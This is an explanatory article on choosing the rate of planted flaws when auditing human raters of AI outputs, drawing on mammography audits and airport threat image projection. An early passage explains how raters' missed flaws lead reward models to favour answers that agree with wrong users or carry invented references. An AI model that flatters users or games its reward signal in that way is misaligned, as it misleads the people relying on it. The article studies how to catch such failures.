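# How Often to Plant Flaws When Auditing Human Raters of AI Outputs

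## What planted flaws measure, and why their frequency matters

Planting flaws is a way to audit people whose job is to find mistakes. An auditor puts a known mistake into an item in a checker's ordinary work and records whether the checker catches it. Airport security agencies do this to baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and companies that pay people to rate the outputs of AI models can do the same to their raters. The auditor has to decide what share of the work should carry a planted flaw, and that choice affects both how precise the result is and what it means.

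Ratings matter because developers train on them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a process in which annotators compare pairs of outputs and developers use those preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score new outputs. Developers then adjust the model that produced the outputs so that it scores well. Suppose one answer in a pair contains an invented reference, but the rater misses it and picks that answer because it reads better. The reward model will score similar answers higher, and training will make them more common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two familiar cases of misplaced reward: models that agree with a user who is wrong, and wordy answers that beat concise correct ones.

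RLHF therefore assumes that raters recognise good performance, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) counts among the method's strong assumptions. Developers seldom show that this assumption holds. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, most of the major RLHF papers do not even report how often raters agreed with one another. Agreement would not show that the assumption holds either, since two raters who both overlook the invented reference would still agree.

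### Counting what nobody noticed

The auditor wants to know a rater's miss rate, which is the share of flawed items that the rater passes as sound, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the rater marks as flawed. Neither can be calculated from ordinary work alone. A log might show that a rater flagged 12 outputs in 1,000, but not whether the batch held 12 flawed outputs or 40. Radiology has the same problem. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning of the error. Experts can re-check the outputs, but this takes a lot of reading when flaws are rare. If 1% of outputs are flawed, the experts must read about 10,000 to come across 100 flawed ones, and they will miss some too.

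Planting avoids this problem because the auditor knows where the flaws are. A planted flaw is one the auditor deliberately put into the work, as opposed to a natural flaw, which the AI system produced itself. To measure false alarms, the auditor also needs some outputs that are certainly sound. A known-answer item is any item, flawed or sound, whose correct rating the auditor already knows (labelling platforms often call these "gold" or "golden" questions). Sound items can be hard to find. Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious, and a long answer from a language model may be no easier to certify as sound.

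The audit measures only the miss rate on planted flaws. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in their framework for human oversight that whether people catch an AI system's errors depends on both the person's ability and how detectable the errors are. If the planted flaws are crude, the audit will underestimate how often a rater misses subtle natural ones.

Chance adds an error of its own. If a rater's true miss rate is m and the rater meets n planted flaws, the measured miss rate scatters around m with a standard error of

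√( m(1 − m) / n )

A rater either catches or misses each planted flaw, so each result has variance m(1 − m), where m is the rater's true miss rate. Averaging n independent results divides that variance by n. If a rater truly misses 30% of flaws, an audit with 100 planted flaws has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and about 95% of such audits would give a miss rate between 21% and 39%. With 10 planted flaws, the standard error is 14.5 points and the range is roughly 2% to 58%, because a single lapse or lucky catch moves the result by ten points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many planted flaws.

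The formula can mislead when n is very small. If a rater catches all ten planted flaws, the measured miss rate is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty. But a rater who misses 26% of flaws in the long run will still catch all ten about one time in twenty.

### What planting does to prevalence

The obvious remedy is to plant more. The planting rate, s, is the share of all items in a rater's stream that carry a planted flaw. The natural prevalence, p, is the share of ordinary, unplanted items that contain a flaw. The rater meets both kinds mixed together, and the share of flawed items in the mixture is the apparent prevalence, q:

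q = s + (1 − s)p

If a share s of the items are planted flaws, and a fraction p of the rest are already flawed, the overall share of flawed items is q = s + (1 − s)p. With p = 1% and s = 10%, q = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%. Flaws then seem to the rater about eleven times as common as they really are, and the auditor planted more than nine in ten of the flaws the rater sees.

| Planting rate | Apparent prevalence if 1% of ordinary items are flawed | Apparent prevalence if 10% of ordinary items are flawed |
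|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 28.0% |
| 40% | 40.6% | 46.0% |

Planting distorts apparent prevalence most when a flaw is rare. A planting rate of 10% nearly doubles the apparent prevalence of a flaw that already affects 10% of outputs. Raters do not observe q directly, but form an impression of it from the flaws they catch and any feedback the auditor gives them.

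### The low-prevalence effect

The prevalence of flaws matters if it changes the share that people catch. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures meant to resemble X-rays, and varied how often a tool was there. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). They raised hardly any false alarms, though people did raise them in the more complex screening tasks that Wolfe's group used in 2007. Wolfe reports the same effect in radiologists, in cytologists reading cervical cancer tests and in newly trained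 airport screeners.

In signal detection theory, the standard model of yes-or-no judgments, a rater's miss rate can go up for two reasons. The rater may need more evidence before reporting a flaw (a higher criterion), or may be less able to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, whatever their criterion (lower sensitivity). Suppose the rater's evidence that an output is flawed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound outputs and on 2 for flawed ones. The distance between the centres is the sensitivity. A rater who reports a flaw whenever the evidence exceeds 1 will miss 16% of flawed outputs and raise a false alarm on 16% of sound ones.

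If that rater becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 1.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%. If the threshold stays at 1 but the flaws are harder to see, so that the centres are only 1.5 apart, misses also rise to 31% but false alarms stay at 16%. An auditor who plants only flawed items cannot tell these two cases apart, which is the main reason to include sound known-answer items as well.

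Rarity seems to affect mostly the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence when targets were rare. The criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not change consistently. The shift was larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. The true average is probably somewhat smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, a common sign of publication bias. The analysis also covered fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, because the rest lacked the necessary data.

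A changed criterion may not be the whole explanation. People who keep finding nothing also stop searching sooner. Some misses are response errors. Madhavan and colleagues describe an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff that let observers correct their previous response, which showed that a large share of the errors at low prevalence were hasty "no" answers from people who had seen the target. More recently, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. All of these could plausibly happen to someone who has already rated hundreds of chatbot answers that day.

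Still, most of the evidence on prevalence comes from visual tasks, in which participants looked for letters, weapons or tumours. Rating a model's output usually means reading it, checking its claims and perhaps comparing it with another output, so there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In some categorisation experiments, people sorted items that shade gradually from one category into another. When one category became rarer and they got no feedback, they included more borderline cases in it, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues review this work alongside several applied visual tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells. In those tasks, removing feedback eliminated the cautious shift but did not reliably reverse it. Judging without feedback whether an answer is slightly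 misleading is arguably more like the categorisation experiments than like searching a bag for a gun. Heavy planting could therefore make a rater's miss rate on borderline flaws look worse than it is in ordinary work.

### Rare kinds of flaw

Some kinds of flaw are far rarer than others, and overall prevalence can hide this. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied how rarity affects detection using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Laboratories struggle to run enough trials to study very rare targets, but the game supplied about 200 million. Of its 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association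 for Psychological Science. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Misses in the game had no real consequences, but the pattern suggests that players tracked the frequency of each item separately and did not simply respond to how often bags contained anything forbidden.

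If an auditor plants only invented references, these become common in the outputs that raters see, while arithmetic slips stay as rare as before, and the audit gives no information about how often raters miss those slips. If the auditor instead spreads 100 planted flaws evenly over twenty kinds, each kind gets five observations, which is far too few to estimate a separate miss rate.

### The trade-off

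Suppose a rater handles 1,000 outputs a month, of which 1% are naturally flawed. Planting flaws at a rate of 1% only doubles the apparent prevalence, so the rater has little reason to change habits. But it produces only ten observations a month, which is barely enough to distinguish a rater who misses a tenth of all flaws from one who misses half. Planting at 10% produces a hundred observations, but the rater then spends a tenth of their time on outputs the company did not need rated.

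That larger sample may give a precise estimate of the wrong miss rate. Suppose raters behaved like the volunteers of 2005, who missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%. A company that plants flaws at 10% would measure a miss rate of about 16%. If it applied that rate to a project with no planted flaws and 1,000 natural ones in 100,000 ratings, it would expect raters to miss 160 flaws, but they would actually miss 300. The company would underestimate the number of missed flaws by nearly half, and its narrow error bars would not reflect this error because they only account for chance variation.

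The mistake is to apply the figure from the planted stream to work outside it. Raters may well catch more of the natural flaws in the planted stream too, because adding known targets can itself raise detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a letter search. A company that always planted flaws at 10% in all its work would have a fairer measurement, provided that the planted flaws resembled the natural ones.

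Raters can also adapt in ways that spoil the measurement even there. A rater who sees a planted flaw in every tenth item has many chances to learn what planted flaws look like, and may start looking for little else. Or the rater may start to see flaws in sound items. Madhavan and colleagues trained people to screen luggage with a weapon in 20%, 50% or 100% of bags, then tested them all on unfamiliar weapons in 20% of bags. People trained at 20% raised false alarms on 2% of harmless bags, compared with 19% for those trained at 50% and 42% for those trained at 100%. The groups did not differ significantly when the test used the same weapons as the training, and no auditor would plant a flaw in every item. But false alarms also harm AI training, because a sound answer that a rater wrongly marks down becomes an example of what the model should avoid.

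## Cancer cases slipped slowly into a mammography service

Breast cancer screening offers the clearest example of sparse planting. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, to the everyday work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital in Boston. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, and its prevalence rose only from about 0.3% of mammograms to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single sitting of about three hours, at a cancer prevalence of 50%.

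Those prevalence figures imply roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms over the nine months, so planted cancers were about 0.7% of everything the radiologists read. The whole practice saw a little more than one planted cancer a week, and any one radiologist would see one about every two and a half months.

### How the cases went in

The practice read its screening mammograms in batches, a few hours or days after the patient's visit, so the researchers could add cases without keeping anyone waiting. Each added case needed a fictitious name, date of birth and record numbers, and a suitable history. Nearly half came with earlier mammograms for comparison.

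The normal cases came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Some of the cancers had been caught by screening and confirmed by biopsy. The rest came from mammograms taken a year or two before diagnosis, which the original reader had passed as negative although the tumour was visible in hindsight. Including these missed cancers probably made the set harder than a random sample, and Wolfe later called the cases fairly subtle. The miss rate in the clinic is therefore an uncertain guide to how many natural cancers the service missed. The comparison between the two settings does not have this problem, because both used the same images.

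The radiologists had all consented to the study, so they had reason to expect test cases, but none reported recognising one. They learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, so a radiologist who read a planted cancer as normal was not told. Going by the error rates below, the practice would have received about 45 notices (35 for cancers and 10 for normal cases), or roughly three per radiologist in nine months. The radiologists therefore had little chance to learn what planted cases looked like. Someone auditing raters of AI outputs could skip even these notices, because the company can remove ratings of planted outputs from its training data without telling the raters.

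### The same cancers, missed more often

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. In the later session, they missed 12% of the same cancers. Evans and colleagues excluded from that figure every reading in which a radiologist saw a case for the second time. False positives rose from 20% of normal cases in the clinic to 27% in the later session, but that difference was not statistically significant.

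All six later readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, including a 10 mm patch of calcifications in a 56-year-old woman, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The tumours were therefore visible, but this is only weak evidence that their rarity caused the misses, because a single radiologist read each case in the clinic and could have had an occasional lapse at any prevalence. If every later reader had a 12% chance of missing any given cancer, whatever its difficulty, all six would find it 46% of the time (0.88⁶), close to the observed seven in 15 (47%). The evidence for an effect of prevalence is the gap between the two miss rates.

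*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a larger Swedish comparison, found a similar gap. It used 379 mammograms from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 from healthy women. Radiologists had already made a decision on each one in ordinary screening. Three other radiologists read them all as a single list without knowing what share were cancers, although two of the three had co-written the study. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised that cancer was common in the list and became more willing to report it.

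| Reading | Cancer prevalence | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues, later session | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | ordinary screening level | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, later reading | 50% | 19% | 33% |

The Swedish study planted no cancer cases, so its first reading took place at natural prevalence. Its weakness is that different radiologists did the two readings with different information. The original radiologists knew about each woman's earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, while the later ones saw only the current images.

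### The price of planting so few

Fifty planted cancers are not many. For counts this small, an interval devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson works better than the simple standard error:

( m̂ + z²/2n ± z√( m̂(1 − m̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here m̂ is the share of planted flaws that people missed, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives the range of true miss rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 15 misses in 50 planted flaws, that range is about 19% to 44%.

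The range for a single radiologist's miss rate is too wide to be much use. Evans and colleagues report an average of eight inserted cases per radiologist, about half of them cancers, though 100 cases among 14 people is closer to seven each. Missing one cancer in four gives an interval of roughly 5% to 70% for the true miss rate, and a radiologist who caught all four could still have a rate as high as 49%.

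The researchers also could not control which radiologist got which case, so they treated the whole practice as one observer. Their 30% is an average, so it could hide one very careless reader among thirteen careful ones. The six radiologists who took part in both phases had done 41% of the readings in the clinic. The pattern was the same in those readings alone, but the evidence was weaker because there were so few cases.

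Planting 50 cancers for each radiologist would have required 700 in all, which would have taken ten and a half years at this pace. Planting them within nine months, with as many normal cases, would have raised prevalence to between 8% and 9%. Evans and colleagues thought clinicians would immediately notice something unusual if prevalence reached even 10%.

Raters of AI outputs may partly avoid this problem because they can review more items. By the estimate above, each radiologist read fewer than 60 of these screening mammograms a month. At the same 0.7% planting rate, a rater who handles 1,000 outputs a month would see 50 planted flaws in about seven months.

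### Rarity or the laboratory

The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the radiologists believed a real patient depended on their answer, but in the later session they knew they were in an experiment and that finding a cancer would change nobody's treatment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that the ideal experiment is impossible. Nobody could raise cancer prevalence to 50% in a working clinic without the staff noticing, and lowering it to 1% in a laboratory would require radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

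They also argue that any rival explanation would have to make people miss more cancers when they think they are doing their real job, and that motivation should make them miss fewer. This seems right about motivation, but people may also look harder when they know that someone is checking. *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* (2012) gives four reasons why test results may not carry over to the clinic: scrutiny, artificial surroundings, over-simplified answers and the prevalence of abnormal cases.

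The false positives are another reason for doubt. If the two settings had differed only in the radiologists' criterion, then on the bell-curve model the rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false positives from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%. With just 50 normal cases, the Wilson interval for that 20% reaches down to 11%, so chance could explain most of the shortfall. Taken at face value, though, the numbers suggest that sensitivity was also lower in the clinic. Caruso and colleagues found no consistent effect of rarity on sensitivity, so the setting or the averaging over 14 different readers may have contributed.

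Direct comparisons of clinic and laboratory disagree. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists did better on the same mammograms in the clinic than in a laboratory. If laboratories generally make readers worse, the effect of rarity must have been strong enough to outweigh that. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic.

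Soh and colleagues had ten readers of screening mammograms each reread 200 of their own past cases, up to a tenth of which were cancers. The readers tended to do better than they had the first time, although few of the individual changes were statistically significant. Five of them took the test both at their usual workplace and in a laboratory, with no clear difference, which suggests that the room matters little. The improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers had aimed to include as many cancers that the reader had missed as cancers the reader had caught. With that selection, a second reading will tend to look better whatever the conditions.

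The rarity of cancer probably explains a good part of the gap in Boston, since both kinds of error changed in the direction seen in laboratory studies of prevalence, but how much it explains is uncertain. Wolfe has suggested that perhaps half of all errors in screening come from low prevalence. For that to be true, rarity would have to account for most of the Boston gap. A cleaner test would keep the readers in the clinic throughout. Evans and colleagues propose also inserting the same cases at the second stage of evaluation, where radiologists know that cancer is much more common.

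### Whether 1% is slow enough

Slow planting is attractive because it barely changes the radiologists' working conditions, which no laboratory session can reproduce. The radiologists reported their findings as usual and thought the planted cases were real patients, and most of the cases they saw were still normal.

However, adding 50 cancers to the roughly 21 expected among the ordinary mammograms made cancer about three times as common. Evans and colleagues considered this change too small to influence detection, but the logarithmic pattern in the phone-game data of *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* suggests otherwise. Under that pattern, tripling the frequency of a rare target has about half the effect of multiplying it by ten. The 2005 volunteers' miss rate was 14 percentage points higher at 1% prevalence than at 10%. If the same slope continued below 1%, the radiologists' miss rate for these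 cancers would have been about 7 points higher at the natural prevalence of 0.3%.

That figure is speculative because it applies results from volunteers looking for tools to experts looking for tumours. The notices may also have limited any distortion, because a radiologist who learned that a suspicious case was planted had no reason to conclude that cancer had become more common among real patients. But any error would probably have made the readers look better than they were in ordinary work.

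### The proposal for routine audits

Evans and colleagues found inserting the cases laborious, but thought that a service could turn the method into an unobtrusive routine audit of individuals or groups. *A method and system for in-service monitoring and training* (2007), a European patent application, had already described software that slips proven cases into a radiologist's work, in a fixed pattern or at random, and alerts the radiologist to each misdiagnosis. Readers would learn more from such alerts than from the notices in Boston, but would also have more chances to learn what planted cases look like.

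Since then, no breast screening service seems to have routinely inserted cancer cases covertly. Screening programmes have instead tested their readers openly, using test sets that contain far more cancers than their ordinary work. The results give some information about real performance. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers’ Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, found that readers with unusually poor test results detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for other readers.

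The proportion of cancers in a test may affect how well it ranks readers. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017), 83 radiologists each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read a fifth set two years later. With 15 cancers in the set, radiologists who detected more in the test also tended to detect more in practice, though the correlation was only 0.33 (measured on the cases that experts would have recalled). With 30 cancers, it was −0.28, which is not statistically different from zero. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a test with many cancers can rank readers wrongly as well as misestimate how much they miss.

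Routine insertion might also disturb the reading of real cases. In *Assessing the effect of a true-positive recall case in screening mammography*, Lewis, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2014) had eight radiologists read two sets of 40 mammograms. One set included two extra, fairly easy cancers placed shortly before a subtle one. The radiologists performed slightly worse on that set, but the difference was not significant.

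*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening* (Phelps, Callen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed members of the Association of University Radiologists about using fictional patients to monitor performance. Only 153 of 1,503 replied, and of those, 31% were in favour and 44% against. Nearly nine in ten saw the time taken from clinical work as a barrier. 84% expected confusion when a radiologist tried to call in an abnormal result for a patient who did not exist, and 63% thought radiologists would be distracted by constantly wondering which cases were real.

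## Fictional threats in airport baggage screening

Many airports routinely use covert testing, unlike breast screening services. Their threat image projection (TIP) software adds stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags as security officers, called screeners, inspect them. The software runs all year and usually plants a threat in 1% to 4% of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted threats and 728 screeners.

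### From stored picture to feedback

For cabin baggage, the software inserts a picture of a randomly chosen threat somewhere in the X-ray of a randomly chosen bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had planted one. If it had, the software records a hit and removes the picture, and the screener inspects the bag again. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. A screener who fails to react in time also gets a message, and the software records a miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Screeners therefore learn about every planted threat, whereas the Boston radiologists never heard about the planted cancers they had missed.

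The airport that Buser and colleagues studied planted threats in 2.9% of cabin bags. It had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 pictures that showed some 250 objects from four angles. At least 60% of the pictures were of bombs, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. The screeners knew that the software was monitoring them.

Airports plant fictional threats both to measure screeners and to stop threats from seeming rare. If one bag in 100,000 contained a real weapon, planting at 2.9% would make weapons appear about 2,900 times as common. This increase is part of the benefit for an airport, although it would distort an audit of radiologists. Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), confirmed the low-prevalence effect in professional screeners doing a laboratory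 task. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Transportation Security Administration uses planted images to keep screeners attentive and to maintain their skill at recognising objects they rarely see.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate (the share of planted threats they catch) falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

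The hit rate is also the only thing TIP measures well in cabin screening. When a screener flags a bag with no planted threat, the software cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real weapon or a bottle of liquid over the size limit. Among the 333 cabin screeners Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the share of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19%.

Reliable false alarm rates would help to separate caution (the criterion) from skill (sensitivity), but the simplest version of signal detection theory fits this work badly. It assumes that the evidence varies equally in bags with and without a threat, whereas Buser cites studies in which it varied more in bags with a threat. An auditor who assumes equal variation could therefore mistake a change in caution for a change in skill.

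Hold baggage screening is easier to audit because the screeners often work out of sight of the bags. The software can therefore insert complete X-rays of fictional bags and count false alarms on the harmless ones.

### How many planted threats a fair comparison needs

The standard error describes how precisely an audit measures one screener. An airport deciding whom to retrain also needs to know whether the differences between screeners' scores are real, which test theory expresses as reliability. The theory treats each measured score as a true score plus a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the measured scores is the variance of the true scores, σ²_T, plus the variance of the errors, σ²_e. Reliability is the share that comes from true differences:

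r = σ²_T / ( σ²_T + σ²_e )

At a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variance between screeners' scores is due to chance. According to the guidelines that Buser and colleagues cite, this is enough for comparing groups. Decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

Nobody can observe true scores, so the researchers split each screener's planted threats into two halves and correlated the hit rates across screeners. They paired threats that came one after the other, put one of each pair into each half at random, and averaged the results of 10,000 such splits. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

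r_k = k·r / ( 1 + (k − 1)·r )

Here r is the reliability of the original test and r_k is the reliability of a test k times as long. The formula follows from the definition of reliability, because having k times as many observations divides the error variance by k and leaves the true variance unchanged. The returns diminish quickly. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability only to 0.82.

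The formula's predictions for TIP closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues observed, even though every image is a new combination of threat and bag and a screener's skill can change within six months. The researchers could therefore use the formula to calculate how many planted threats each screener needed.

| Reliability | Threats needed, first half-year | Threats needed, eighth half-year | Threats needed, average of all eight | Planting rate that would supply the average number |
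|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 | 4.0% |

The last column is calculated from the airport's workload. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted threats per half-year, so at a planting rate of 2.9% they inspected about 12,000 bags. With that many bags, planting at 1% yields just enough data for a rough comparison of groups, and planting at 4% yields enough for serious decisions about individuals. This assumes that screeners would catch the same share of threats at either rate, which the low-prevalence effect makes doubtful.

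Averages also don't show the screeners who did little X-ray work. In the first half-year, 16% of them were shown too few planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, and 52% were shown too few for 0.9. By the eighth half-year, those shares had risen to 53% and 100%.

Short evaluation periods make the problem worse. In the United States, managers must check TIP results every month and send screeners who score below a target to remedial training, according to GAO. If American screeners saw planted threats as often as the European ones and differed from one another as much, each would see about 57 threats a month, and their monthly scores would have a reliability of about 0.5. About half of the variance in those scores would be due to chance, so managers could send a screener to retraining because of a few unlucky misses.

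An airport can gather more data by waiting longer, without planting threats more often, but screeners change in the meantime. Hofer and Schwaninger split 16 months of results from hold baggage screeners in two ways. Hit rates on odd and even days correlated at 0.94, while those in the first and last eight months correlated at only 0.75, although each half covered eight months of work in both splits. A low planting rate with a long evaluation period may therefore give a reliable average of a skill that has since changed.

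The airport's figures do not apply directly to other workforces, because reliability depends on how much people differ. If its screeners missed about 10% of planted threats, the numbers in the table imply that their true miss rates had a standard deviation of only about four percentage points. Ranking people that similar takes a lot of data. In a pool of AI raters with an average miss rate of 20% and a standard deviation of ten points, about 60 planted flaws per rater would give a reliability of 0.8. A company that only wants to know the pool's average miss rate does not need to rank its raters.

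### Threats that everyone catches

The number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years because screeners caught more of them. The average hit rate was below 90% in the first five half-years and then rose further, which left less room for good screeners to score above the average (a ceiling effect). The random error in the scores also shrank, but the true differences between screeners shrank faster.

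If half the threats in a library are so obvious that nobody ever misses them, only 100 of 200 planted threats help to distinguish one screener from another. The auditor needs twice as many for the same reliability, which is about the increase that the airport experienced. The obvious threats still take up the screener's time and raise the apparent prevalence, but the auditor learns almost nothing from them.

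Easy threats can even make an audit look more precise. With 200 planted threats, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for a screener who misses 10% and 1.5 points for one who misses 5%. But the more precise estimate is of how often screeners miss obvious threats, which is of little use for judging how often they would miss a carefully hidden bomb.

The difficulty of the threat library can matter more than the planting rate. The cabin screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study encountered a planted threat in one bag in 50, drawn from a standard library that they had practised with for several weeks. Nearly all scored very highly. The correlation between their scores on odd and even days was 0.19 after one month and only 0.33 after seven.

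The 74 hold baggage screeners were tested with a harder image library, in which 64 bombs each appeared in eight bags of graded difficulty. Their correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The software inserted an image once every 30 bags, but half of those images were harmless, so only about one bag in 60 contained a planted bomb, and this lower planting rate produced the better measurement.

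Difficulty was probably not the only reason. Each image in the hold baggage library always showed the same bomb in the same place in the same bag. The cabin software instead inserted threats into whatever bag came along, so some screeners could get easier images than others. Hofer and Schwaninger also did not account for how many planted threats each screener was shown. Still, the gap is large, and Buser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ceiling effects with far more data. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

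Buser and colleagues could not determine why the hit rate rose. The screeners may have improved through experience, training or better recruitment, or they may have become familiar with the pictures. An average screener who worked for all four years would have been shown about 2,800 planted threats. If the software drew evenly from the two libraries, the screener would have seen each picture only once or twice, so remembering particular pictures seems unlikely to explain much of the rise. However, each object appeared in four pictures, and screeners may have learned what projected threats look like in general, much as paid annotators learn to spot test items.

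### Smuggling real objects past the screeners

A reliable TIP score could still measure the wrong ability, such as how well screeners recognise artificial-looking pictures. To check whether TIP measures how well screeners detect real threats, Buser and colleagues used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited objects through the checkpoint in their baggage.

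Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. When a screener's planted hit rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were about 1.46 times as high (95% interval roughly 1.25 to 1.72). This estimate adjusts for the type of object, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the X-ray machine. On average, screeners passed 79% of covert tests. A screener whose planted hit rate was one standard deviation above average would be expected to pass about 85%, and a screener one standard deviation below average about 72%.

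This is good evidence that TIP scores can distinguish better screeners from worse ones, at least at this airport. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one data set and none in another. The new analysis used planted threats from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so it shows that the two scores are correlated but doesn't show that TIP scores can predict a later failure.

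The absolute detection rates agree less well, with screeners catching a larger share of planted threats than of real objects. A manager who took a planted hit rate of 90% at face value would expect screeners to miss 10% of real threats, but they missed 21% in the covert tests.

The 21% depends on how hard the airport made its tests, so it is not the true miss rate for terrorists' bombs either. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds of passing the easiest. A screener with an 85% chance of passing one of the easiest tests would have about a 40% chance of passing one of the hardest. Staff reviewed these difficulty ratings after each test, when they could have known the result, so the true gap may be smaller.

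American covert tests also became harder to pass as they became more realistic. GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003) reports that screeners missed 13% of test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. Detection declined further in the late 1990s, when the objects more closely resembled what a terrorist might use.

Covert tests are too rare to replace planted images. The airport ran about one for every thousand planted threats, and the screeners in the analysis averaged 2.5 tests each, far too few to rank them. But pooled across the workforce, the tests can show how far the planted hit rate is from performance on real objects. Similarly, a company could have experts re-check a sample of ordinary outputs and compare the flaws its raters missed there with the planted flaws they missed.

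### Why planted threats are too easy

One reason for the gap is that many projected threats look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In 24%, the software had combined the threat and the bag badly. For example, a bomb passed through the solid heel of a shoe or sat at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. In 26%, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some images had both faults.

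The problem mostly affected loose items in trays. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images in which the software had projected a threat onto shoes, jackets or other loose items, but with only 8% of those in which it had projected one onto a bag or suitcase. A cluttered bag has more places where a threat could plausibly be, and an X-ray often does not show which object lies on top of another.

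*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much this inflated the hit rate by having 83 other screeners search the same images for threats. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, perhaps because they catch the eye before the screener has recognised them. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find, presumably because a screener has to notice the threat before noticing that its position is impossible.

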